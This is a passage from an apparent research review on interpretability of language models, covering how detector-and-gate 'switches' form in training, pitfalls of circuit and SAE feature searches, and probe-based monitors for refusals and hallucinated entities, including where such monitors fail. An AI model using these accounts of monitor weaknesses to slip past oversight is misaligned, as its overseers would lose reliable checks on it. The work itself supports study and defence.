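Gao and Gao trained small four-layer transformers on a synthetic version of their labelling task. In the first two datasets, looking up a label always gave the right answer. All six models learned the task, but none developed a gate that depended on whether a label had repeated.

In a third dataset, the answer was random unless a label had repeated, so the lookup helped only on some prompts. Four of the five models trained on it learned the task, and all four developed a gate. They preferred the looked-up label by about 9 nats when a label had repeated, but by only about 2 nats when none had. In two models, pushing the repeat signal towards "no repeat" reduced the preference from 9 nats to about 1, while pushing in random directions reduced it only to 5.8 and 7.0. Pushing the signal the other way raised the preference from 2.3 to 8.0 nats in one model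 and from 2.0 to 4.0 in another. The direction that worked best varied between models.

Gao and Gao conclude that a gate forms only when training penalises the ungated computation. The third dataset made some kind of gate likely, because any model that predicted well had to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. The penalty came from wrong answers rather than from interference between overlapping features. The experiment supports the broader idea that gates form where an ungated computation does harm, but it doesn't show what harm an ungated German trigram would do.

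### Whether shared parts form first

A detector that serves many computations might form faster than any one of them. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied this effect in *The Neural Race Reduction*, using simplified networks that are linear except for gates that open and close pathways. In one example, the network has M types of input and M types of output, and every route between them passes through the same middle layer.

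Let B₁ be the strength of the weights specific to one input or output type, and B₂ the strength of the shared weights. Leaving out a constant that sets the overall speed, they grow as follows:

rate of change of B₁ = (1/M) × B₁ × B₂ × remaining error

rate of change of B₂ = B₁² × remaining error

If B₁ and B₂ start out equal and M is 7, the shared weights initially grow seven times as fast as the specific weights, because they receive updates from every route the network trains on, while the specific weights receive updates from only a seventh of those routes. The shared weights end up about √7, or 2.6, times as strong as the specific weights.

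A German detector could benefit in the same way because many German sequences can use it. But in Pythia 70M, the detector was accurate before the trigrams depended on it, so they can't have trained it. If sharing explains why it formed so early, the shared benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the frequencies of German words.

The mathematics also leaves out how a network learns a detector, which is the hardest part of the problem. Saxe and colleagues instead specify which gates are open on each example. They suggest that in a large network, gating patterns with more shared pathways will learn faster than others and dominate. This is a reason to expect shared gates, but it doesn't predict when a particular detector will become connected to one.

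### Later studies of checkpoints

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation between behaviour and wiring in larger models. It examined how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", using one model with a billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million.

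The larger model got 99% of its test pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000, and 95% at the end. Its internal mechanism changed much more than its accuracy. Two attention heads in layer 15 initially carried the information about whether the subject was plural, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become more important. Many of the same neurons still detected plural subjects, but their effect now passed through the new head. The most important heads also changed in all ten runs of the smaller model.

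The circuit generally came to rely on fewer neurons, but the decline was not steady. In the larger model, the number of neurons at the subject needed for about half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. By the end, a hand-selected circuit of 18 neurons and one head accounted for about 80% of the effect.

These results make the German case look less unusual because they show that training can keep reconnecting existing parts after behaviour has settled. But they don't replicate the result about gates, because the neurons that detect plural subjects supply an intermediate result needed to choose between "is" and "are", rather than turning on a separate computation.

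Gao and Gao looked more directly for a gate developing during training, using checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models from Ai2. Both models could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested. Between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens of training, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to withhold labels when none had repeated, and the share of such prompts that still received a label fell from 60% to 13%. The 7-billion-parameter model already withheld labels on most of these prompts at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens. By 630 billion tokens, it could also match labels to the right kind of sentence, which the smaller model never learned to do.

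Neither model shows copying, withholding and matching each appearing in turn, although Gao and Gao describe this as a fixed order. Each checkpoint was also tested on only 30 prompts. The wiring differed from that in Qwen. Removing the repeat detectors from the trained 1-billion-parameter model made it produce more labels when none had repeated, the opposite of the effect in Qwen. The order of the behaviours is therefore weak evidence of when the connection between detector and gate formed.

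### Signals of what a model knows

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) studied how a model's signal for whether it can recall a fact develops. They used probes to predict whether a model could complete a statement such as "The director of the movie Inception is". This is a finer distinction than whether a name is familiar. Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for about half of the 3,669 people, films, cities and songs.

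The study labelled a fact "known" if more tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. This is a generous standard, because a fact could count as known even if the model ranked the right answer 400th. The probes distinguish facts the model rates as at least somewhat likely from those it rates as very unlikely.

The signal seems to require a minimum model size. The probes' AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, in Pythia 70M. AUROC rose to 0.84 at 1.4 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 6.9 billion (0.86) or 12 billion (0.85). Tamoyan and colleagues report a steady improvement with size, but they measure the gain in accuracy over a simple guess. Part of that gain comes from the guess becoming less accurate, because the larger models had a more even split between known and forgotten facts.

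They also tested checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model every 5,000 steps. The signal was absent before training and appeared early. Probe accuracy levelled off quickly on the facts used to train the probes, but improved more gradually on new facts. The paper's conclusion describes the signal as levelling off quickly, which matches only the first result. The finished model's probes beat the simple guess by only 2.8 percentage points, so accuracy at the checkpoints gives limited information about when the signal forms.

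These results show that pretraining alone can produce a readable signal about whether a fact is available. They don't show that a base model uses the signal, and Tamoyan and colleagues say it is still unknown how the model learns it. A small model could learn to recognise familiar names before it learns this finer distinction, but the study did not compare when the two signals appear.

### Routing and content in agent memory

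Control may become reliable before the computation it controls does. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that remember information between conversations. A program calls the model separately for three jobs: extracting a fact from a conversation (Write), deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored memory (Manage), and later answering a question from the stored memories (Read).

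For each job, the researchers removed the ten most important features they had found and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. The table compares this change with the effect of removing random features from the same layers, so a value near zero means that the selected features had about the same effect as random ones.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
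| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The smallest models have a detectable circuit for managing memories but not for extracting or using them. In one case, Qwen3 0.6B replaced a stored fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while the 8B model left the fact alone. A small model can therefore issue a valid instruction to change a memory without a good representation of what it is changing.

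The smallest Qwen model still recalled 54% of facts, so it must have had some way to extract them. Its processing may have been spread over too many features for the test to detect. The same problem could explain the low Manage value in the 14B model. In the 8B model, removing 100 Write features instead of 10 raised the effect from 0.224 to 0.358. The method also holds attention patterns fixed and traces only the MLPs.

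The circuit for managing memories may appear first simply because that task has only four possible answers. Mao and colleagues found support for this in a second memory system, A-MEM, whose Write step produces structured keywords and tags. Write already had a detectable circuit there in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The form of the output seems to matter as much as whether the step handles control or content.

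The study compares finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show what one model learns first. The Manage decision is also a word that the surrounding program reads and acts on before calling the model again, not a gate inside a single run of the model. The result is better evidence that control can work without good content than that switches generally form before the computations they control.

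### Three ways to build a switch

In the German case, pretraining first produced two useful parts and then connected them. Base and chat models share entity features, which suggests that post-training can reuse a detector from pretraining. Post-training may also create a new part of the switch, such as the general "harmful request" feature or the default "no" that preference training seems to teach.

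If post-training forms a switch by reusing an existing detector, the base model should already contain the signal, and the signal should affect the base model's predictions, even though it doesn't yet cause the later behaviour. If post-training builds a new gate, the base model might contain the individual concepts but no component that combines them or turns them into a decision.

Gao and Gao's comparison of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-4B suggests that the chat version reuses the base model's label lookup. The same heads still perform most of the lookup, and the direction for repeated labels is positive on all 144 prompts they tested. But all of these prompts contain repeated labels, so they don't show whether the direction still separates such prompts from those without repeated labels.

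Short fine-tuning also changed existing parts more than it built new ones. Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with many labelled examples, expecting to strengthen a group of heads that counteract the model's preference for the most recent label. Those heads' effect stayed about the same, while the lookup heads became about three times as important. The lookup heads changed just as much when the training prompts had few examples, so the number of examples can't explain the change.

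Reusing a part is hard to distinguish from building a new one. OLMo-3's base model already contains a weak version of its later refusal direction, and post-training could strengthen it, connect it to new detectors, or both. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by measuring the detector, the gate and the connection between them at successive post-training checkpoints, as Quirke and colleagues did for the German neuron during pretraining.

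## How common the pattern is

Nobody has counted how many of a language model's behaviours depend on a switch. Researchers found most of the known cases by choosing a behaviour that seemed likely to depend on one and then looking for its parts. They also tended to study the examples that worked best. Quirke and colleagues chose German trigrams that depended heavily on neuron 669, and Zou and colleagues chose concepts that their models located well. Studying such examples helps explain how a switch works, but not how many behaviours lack one.

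Published cases could mislead readers about how common switches are. Suppose 10 of 100 behaviours depend on a switch, and a search finds 8 of these but also wrongly reports a switch for 5% of the other 90. Researchers would then publish 12 or 13 cases, more than a third of them wrong, and readers could not work out that the true share was 10%.

Failed searches would help show how common the pattern is. Few papers report them, but *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) does. It found single neurons that control two behaviours out of four and none that control the other two.

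### What searches miss and what they invent

Researchers usually search for a circuit by damaging one component at a time in a run that works, or by restoring one component at a time in a run that doesn't. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that each approach misses a different kind of connection.

Suppose a neuron fires only when a familiar-name signal and a fact are both present. Damaging either input stops the neuron, so the first approach finds both. Restoring either input alone leaves the neuron off, so the second approach can miss both. If two detectors can each trigger the neuron alone, restoring either one is enough to turn it on, but damaging one changes nothing because the other still triggers it.

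A switch can cause both problems, because its gate needs a signal and some content, and several detectors may supply the signal. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the heads that retrieve facts in Gemma by copying activations from prompts about known names into prompts about unknown ones. This method could have missed a head that works only when another component's activations are copied too.

Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches to sort connections in GPT-2 Small into three types: AND (every input is necessary), OR (any input is enough) and ADDER (the inputs' effects add up). This is the closest anyone has come to counting gates, but the proportions depended on the search method. Testing connections one by one produced roughly equal numbers of each type, while learning which connections to keep produced far more ADDER connections. Even a reliable count of AND connections would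 overstate the number of switches, because an AND can also join two ordinary intermediate results.

Rankings of components vary just as much. In *How Alignment Routes*, the candidate trigger head in Qwen3-8B ranked 149th of 1,152 heads by direct contribution on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. It ranked sixth when Frank instead weakened the detection signal inside each head. The test that identified it covered only the top ten heads from this last ranking.

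Other searches produce false positives. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features that seemed to detect reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning, which activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

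For features that passed this test, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, because Ma and colleagues judged each feature by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting words. Still, the result gives serious reason for caution about features that researchers select only by comparing two kinds of text.

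The penalty that keeps an SAE sparse helps explain the problem. In the simplified version that Ma and colleagues analyse, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the word "wait" contributes 1 along one direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others. The two parts have the same total length, but if the penalty subtracts 0.2, "wait" keeps a coefficient of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning coefficients become zero.

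A signal that seems to detect harm or confidence could also be responding to a few words that usually appear with harm or confidence. This objection applies less to the familiar-name features in Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues required them to work for players, films, cities and songs.

### Separating a condition from an answer

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) made the cleanest attempt so far to separate a condition from the step that depends on it. They gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then eight examples and a new number. The models had to test the condition and then choose the matching word.

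Under this rule alone, the two steps are hard to tell apart, because a true condition always leads to "dog". The researchers therefore also used a rule with the answers swapped. They copied the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, one layer at a time, into a run on the base prompt. The table shows an example with the numbers 7 and 3. Its last two columns give the expected answer if the copied layer holds only whether the condition is true, and if it already holds the answer word.

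| Prompt copied from | Number | Condition | Its own answer | Result if the layer holds the condition | Result if the layer holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 7 | True | dog | dog | dog |
| Different number | 3 | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped answers | 7 | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped answers and different number | 3 | False | dog | cat | dog |

The last two prompts are the informative ones. With swapped answers and the number 7, the condition is true but the answer is "cat". If the layer holds only "true", the answer stays the same because the base prompt's rule turns "true" into "dog", but if the layer already holds "cat", the answer changes.

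In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, layers 20 to 22 held the condition. At those layers, copying from the swapped prompt with the same number never changed the answer, while copying from the one with a different number changed it 97% to 100% of the time. At layer 23, the rates reversed to 99% and 0%.

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B and in six languages, always keeping the answer words in English. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, a single layer met a standard they had set in advance. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where one rate was 57%, below the required 60%. Their selection rule had picked layer 25, but the model met the standard at layer 23.

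The layer might still hold the number itself instead of the truth of the condition. Researchers could test this by copying the layer's state from a prompt that asks whether 4 is greater than 3 into one that asks whether a number is greater than 5. The model would then output "dog" if the layer holds "true" and "cat" if it holds "4". The researchers didn't run this test, but they found that a single learned direction for truth recovered 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction.

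The evidence for other kinds of condition is also weaker than it seems. Gemma 3 4B gave similar results for other thresholds, set membership and vowels, but those tests changed only the number or letter. This changes the condition and the answer together, so the tests can't distinguish between them. For two of the thresholds, the selected layers were 27 and 29, and in the main experiment this model already holds the answer word at those layers.

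### A router that failed to transfer

The researchers then looked for a routing component, which would turn "true" or "false" into the right word. In each model, they trained a subspace of one to eight dimensions so that patching it would swap "dog" and "cat". The swap worked on all 32 held-out prompts in all three models. By the usual standard, this would have been strong evidence for a router.

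A real router should also work with other words, but applying the same subspace to prompts with "fox" and "owl" changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the subspace trained on English prompts swapped "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts at least 97% of the time. The subspace was therefore specific to those two words but not to the language of the rule.

A direction that raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" would behave this way without routing anything. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest that this is largely what they found in the Gemma models. The cosine between the learned directions and the direction for the answer word was 0.15 to 0.39, which is well above chance but leaves most of each learned direction unexplained. In Qwen3-8B the cosine was at most 0.09, so the learned direction there must work some other way.

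Training on two pairs of words at once didn't produce a general router either. In Gemma 3 4B, a subspace trained on the pairs "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" swapped both perfectly, but changed the answer for "fox"/"owl" less than 1% of the time. It worked up to 46% of the time for "flag"/"approve", which is close in meaning to "block"/"allow".

Despite these failures, the model could still have a reusable gate. It could use the truth value to direct attention to the right word in the rule, then copy that word. Attention would then act as the gate, and there would be no separate routing direction to transfer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that mostly the same heads mattered whether they changed the condition or swapped the answers, which fits this explanation. Changing the truth value while freezing the later attention weights would test this explanation directly.

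### Routing logic in the last layer

The condition in these experiments appears somewhat past the middle of the network. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a case much further from the early-switch pattern. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, Balogh found readable routing logic only in the final MLP.

Balogh assigns roles to 27 of that MLP's 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most text, and each responds to a different sign of predictable language, such as a list or a concrete reference. Neuron 2123 is strongly active on 11% of tokens, mainly those where few of the seven are active. The other 19 are often active at the same time as neuron 2123. Some push the prediction towards common words such as "the", some suppress wrong candidates, and some mark boundaries such as the ends of paragraphs.

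The number of active consensus neurons predicts how much the MLP helps. When none is active, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points on average. When four are active, the gain is 1.4 points, and when all seven are active, the MLP lowers the probability by 2.0 points.

Neuron 2123 doesn't control anything measurable, although it looks like a switch that calls for extra processing on difficult tokens. Removing it changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. An earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), also forced it on and found no measurable effect. Removing all 20 neurons in the exception group raises perplexity by only 2.1%. Balogh therefore compares neuron 2123 to a vote counter, whose removal doesn't change the result of an election.

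Neuron 2123 also cannot control other neurons in its layer, because all the neurons in an MLP read the same input at the same time. It is in the final layer, so it could only affect the normalisation and the scoring of tokens that follow.

Whether the MLP hurts predictions on easy tokens depends on the measure. Removing the whole MLP when all seven consensus neurons are active still raises perplexity by 10.1%, compared with 43.3% when none are active. Average probability and perplexity can disagree because perplexity gives much more weight to very unlikely tokens. Suppose the MLP lowers one correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises another's from 0.001 to 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.43, but perplexity over the two tokens improves by a factor of about three.

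The evidence that only the final layer has this structure is weak. Balogh searched every layer automatically for groups of neurons that are active together. The overlap between two neurons is the number of tokens that activate both, divided by the number that activate at least one. The highest overlap in layers 0 to 10 was 0.384, compared with 0.998 for the known group in layer 11. But the automatic search found an overlap of only 0.123 in layer 11, so it missed the known group and could have missed similar groups in other layers.

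The earlier paper's results are less extreme. Balogh reported consensus structure in six of the 12 layers, including the first, and single "gateway" neurons in layers 1 to 3 that are active on tokens needing slight nonlinear processing. The pattern was clearest in the last layer.

Balogh also found no comparable pattern in two larger GPT-2 models, but the reported results are for layer 11, which is near the middle of the 24-layer model and about a third of the way up the 36-layer one. In the 24-layer model, Balogh checked the neuron that is also numbered 2123, but there is no reason to expect neurons with the same number to have the same role in separately trained models. If the structure forms in the final layer, as *Darkness Visible* predicts, the layer 11 results would not show it.

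### The cases side by side

The table compares these two cases with the others on the four tests for a switch: (1) an early signal, (2) little content, (3) control in both directions and (4) an effect that passes through the gated computation.

Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so it is near 0 close to the input and near 1 close to the output. If a test is in neither of the last two columns, the signal failed it or nobody has tried it. The table leaves out attention heads with no known detector and gates that designers built in, such as expert routers.

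| Study | Signal and gate | Relative depth | Gated computation | Models | Passes | Partly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Gao | Repeated label; attention leaves the first token | Starts at 0.03–0.25, complete at 0.64 | Label lookup | Qwen3-4B | 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Familiar name; attention to the name | Signal 0.35, gate 0.69–0.77 | Fact retrieval | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2, 3 |
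| Lindsey and colleagues | Familiar name; "can't answer" features | – | Refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Srivastav; Liu and colleagues | Output language; no gate identified | Steering works at 0.25–0.61 in Qwen3-4B | Putting a meaning into words | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite | 1, 2, 3 | – |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Harmful request; no gate identified | 0.53–0.58 | Building up a refusal | Sarvam-30B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
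| *How Alignment Routes* | Political sensitivity; trigger head | Signal 0.42–0.44, gate 0.47 in Qwen3-8B | Amplifying refusal | Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 3, 4 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Injected thought; features for "No" | Signal 0.61, gate 0.73–0.98 | Little beyond the choice of "Yes" or "No" | Gemma3-27B | 2, 3 | – |
| Zou and colleagues | Injected thought; gate heads | Middle layers | Reporting its position | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | 2, 3 | – |
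| Quirke and colleagues | German text; threshold of later neurons (likely) | 0.50 | Completing trigrams | Pythia 70M | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Sheng and colleagues | Expected length; score of the closing marker | Later layers | Further reasoning | Qwen-based models | 1 | 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Confidence; choice of "Wait" | – | Further reasoning | Three 32B models | 1, 3 | – |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Need for a tool; no gate identified | – | Calling a tool | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | – | 1, 3 |
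| Thavarasa and Sukumar | Truth of a condition; no gate identified | 0.56–0.75 | Choosing a word | Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3-8B | 1, 2, 3 | – |
| Balogh | Difficult token; no gate identified | 0.92 | Final MLP | GPT-2 Small | – | – |

No case clearly passes all four tests. Output language, the German neuron and the truth of a condition each pass three. Fewer cases pass the fourth test than any other. Only the German neuron passes it outright, and that result comes from trigrams chosen because they depend on the neuron through later layers.

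"Early" usually means the middle of the network. Of the nine cases with a layer number, six have a signal entirely within the middle third. The layer ranges for output language and the truth of a condition overlap that third, and only the final MLP in GPT-2 Small is wholly outside it. Language is the clearest case of a signal that is available sooner. It can be read in the first few layers of Claude, although steering with it works best in later layers.

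Some of these depths reflect choices by the researchers. In the main experiment on injected thoughts, they added each thought at layer 37 of 62, so no detector could respond earlier. The choice of token also matters, because a signal can form fairly early at the relevant word but appear late if a probe reads it at the end of the prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, the signal for whether the condition is true depends most on the activations at the number in layers 14 and 15, a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.44, and reaches the last token only in later layers. The familiar-name signal looks early partly because Ferrando and colleagues read it at the name.

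Researchers have identified a detector and a separate gate in only five of the 14 cases: repeated labels, political sensitivity, injected thoughts in Gemma3-27B and both studies of familiar names. In most of the others, they can read or change a signal but haven't found what it controls. The gate in those cases may not be a compact part. When Kompella and Mahajan add the harm direction once in Sarvam-30B, its effect fades within about two layers, and refusals appear only when they add it again at every token.

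### From small models to larger ones

The open models in the table have between 70 million and 32 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only proprietary model, and the evidence for its switch comes from prompts where the tracing method worked well. Results from small open models could carry over to larger ones in two ways. The larger model might contain a similar signal, or it might use the same kind of compact part to act on the signal.

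These signals seem to carry over fairly well between models. The signal for whether a condition is true appears at a similar relative depth in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and probes detect familiarity signals in several model families. Some signals are clearer in larger models, such as the one in Pythia for whether the model can recall a fact.

Single components carry over less well between models. Removing a single French neuron did far less harm in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. *How Alignment Routes* compares four pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. In every pair, the strongest effect of a single head on refusal was weaker in the larger model. These comparisons track only the strongest neuron or head, so the total effect could be the same in larger models but spread over more parts. Wiring can also differ between model families, as it does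 for the repeat detectors in Qwen and OLMo-2.

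## Reading switches to monitor a model

A monitor reads a model's activations or output and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Reading a switch takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the signal anyway. But the signal contains only information the model has computed. A familiar-name signal reflects how the model has classified the situation, and a refusal signal, like the early signals for tool calls, reflects what the model is likely to do next. Neither signal necessarily tracks whether an answer is right, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

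### A marker for refusal but none for error

Kazei tested this difference with 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. A small model that lacks the answer either refuses or *confabulates*, meaning it gives a confident wrong answer. Kazei trained probes on the activations just before the reply and compared them with classifiers given only the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. This comparison matters because a classifier can easily flag a question that names a recent year without looking inside the model.

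On questions that Qwen3-1.7B either refused or got wrong, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting which it would do. The margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama result is within the noise. The probe's advantage in predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was only 2.4 points, also within the noise.

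Kazei then searched 32,768 SAE features in Qwen's last layer. One feature promotes "As", the usual first word of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff…"). It was active on all 147 refusals but also on 49% of the 402 wrong answers. A monitor that flagged every response where this feature was active would flag about 344 of these responses, only 43% of them refusals. A threshold on the feature's strength might do better.

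No feature marked wrong answers in general. The best candidates responded to topics, phrasing or the format of an attempted answer. The search covered one SAE at one layer, and that SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so a signal for wrong answers could still exist.

Even a perfect refusal monitor would not catch wrong answers. Qwen attempted 637 of the questions and got 402 of them wrong, and the monitor would detect no refusal in any of the 637. A model that answers by default can make something up without any switch turning on. In a model that refuses by default, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a confabulation can occur when a familiarity signal suppresses the refusal, but the same signal is also active before correct answers. Neither a refusal feature nor a familiarity feature can therefore separate confabulations from correct answers on its own.

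A probe that combines many directions does better in some models. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the correctness probe for Llama beat the text classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The Llama probe also kept 81% of its advantage over guessing the most common outcome when Kazei tested it on a new question set without retraining, while the advantage disappeared in Qwen and Gemma. Kazei suggests that Llama's post-training, which includes a stage on factual accuracy, may explain the difference. Model size is probably not the cause, because Qwen3-4B's margin on PopQA was almost as small as the 1.7B model's.

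### Detecting invented names in long answers

The strongest practical evidence comes from trained probes rather than any identified switch. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in answers several paragraphs long. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. In passages where the researchers had planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

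The basic probe gives each token i a probability of belonging to an invented item:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the activation 95% of the way through the network, and w and b are learned. The item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the mistake may be only in the last digits of a date. A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that can change what the model writes.

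The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best of three measures based on the model's output. Two use next-token probabilities. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B: output / linear / LoRA | Llama 3.3 70B: output / linear / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.760 / 0.854 / 0.894 | 0.714 / 0.867 / 0.905 |
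| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665 / 0.856 / 0.896 | 0.647 / 0.873 / 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 / 0.918 / 0.965 | 0.842 / 0.948 / 0.983 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.852 / 0.845 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.864 / 0.875 |

The probes did well on HealthBench and MATH without training on either. Their advantage was largest on long answers. On short answers and maths, the linear probe for the 8B model did slightly worse than the best output measure.

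Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short ones, but probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

A probe attached to one model also worked on text written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that the probes mostly pick up how plausible a claim looks to any model that reads it, rather than the writing model's decision to answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a monitor built on this idea. A separate model reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and a linear probe on its middle layers predicts whether the answer goes beyond the passages. The AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 across answers from six models.

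Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are not yet reliable enough for general use. On LongFact, the best probe for the 70B model caught 72% of the invented items at a threshold that also wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. They also used the probe scores to stop the model partway through risky answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the monitor, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the monitor to cut its errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers.

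Later work has kept the same general approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear and nonlinear probes on Qwen2.5-7B with the LongFact annotations and also reported gains over output measures. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one probe to locate claims in text from Gemma 3 12B and another to judge them. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on prepared test data. In actual use, where the first probe had to find the claims, 85% of the monitor's alarms were right, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

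### When most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises an alarm on 5% of the other 980. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so 27% of its alarms are correct. If 200 of the questions were unanswerable, the same monitor would raise 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, and 82% would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common unanswerable questions are.

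The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share caught / false-alarm rate)

which gives (20/980) × (0.90/0.05) = 18/49 in the first case. Catching all 20 unanswerable questions would add only two true alarms. To make half the alarms right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%. For rare problems, then, reducing false alarms usually matters more than catching the last few cases.

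At this base rate, most alarms from the best LongFact probe would be false. If 20 of 1,000 names and dates were invented, a probe that catches 72% of them and flags 10% of the rest would raise about 14 true alarms and 98 false ones. Rathmayr and colleagues measured a similar drop in performance. Their best probe had an F1 score of 0.76 on a test set where 35% of answers were unsupported, but 0.40 on answers from two models that made such errors about 10% of the time. The lower error rate alone explains part of that drop, though those models' errors may also be harder to spot.

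Whether 49 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged questions. Sending all 67 to a slower fact-checker takes about 7% as much work as checking every question, and it could still find 18 of the 20 problems. Refusing to answer them would deny users 49 good answers.

### Features that respond to wording

A monitor can also score well by tracking words that usually accompany the condition of interest. Among the supposed reasoning features described earlier, Ma and colleagues examined 248 that inserted words alone had failed to activate. Many of these still responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of "We are given". Such a feature could still be useful on text that resembles its training data, but it would miss a model that reasoned in a different style.

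The two kinds of counterexample from that study can test any monitor that reads a switch. The first keeps the wording but removes the condition, and the second keeps the condition but changes the wording. Kazei's refusal signal would be a good candidate, because all 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Adding a recent year to a question about ancient history, or asking about a recent event without a date, would show how much the signal depends on the named year.

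### How monitors fail

**The detector can be wrong.** In the Karpathy example, familiarity features were active although Claude didn't know the answer. This failure produces confident errors about well-known subjects that the monitor doesn't flag. An average over all questions can hide these errors if most test questions use obscure or invented names. It helps to report the monitor's misses separately for famous and obscure subjects, and to test famous subjects about whom the model lacks the requested fact.

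**The signal can weaken on unfamiliar input.** In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict unreliable answers and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They used a score where 1 means a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 means chance. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.35 when trained only on a different task. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training to use, scored 0.57 in all three cases.

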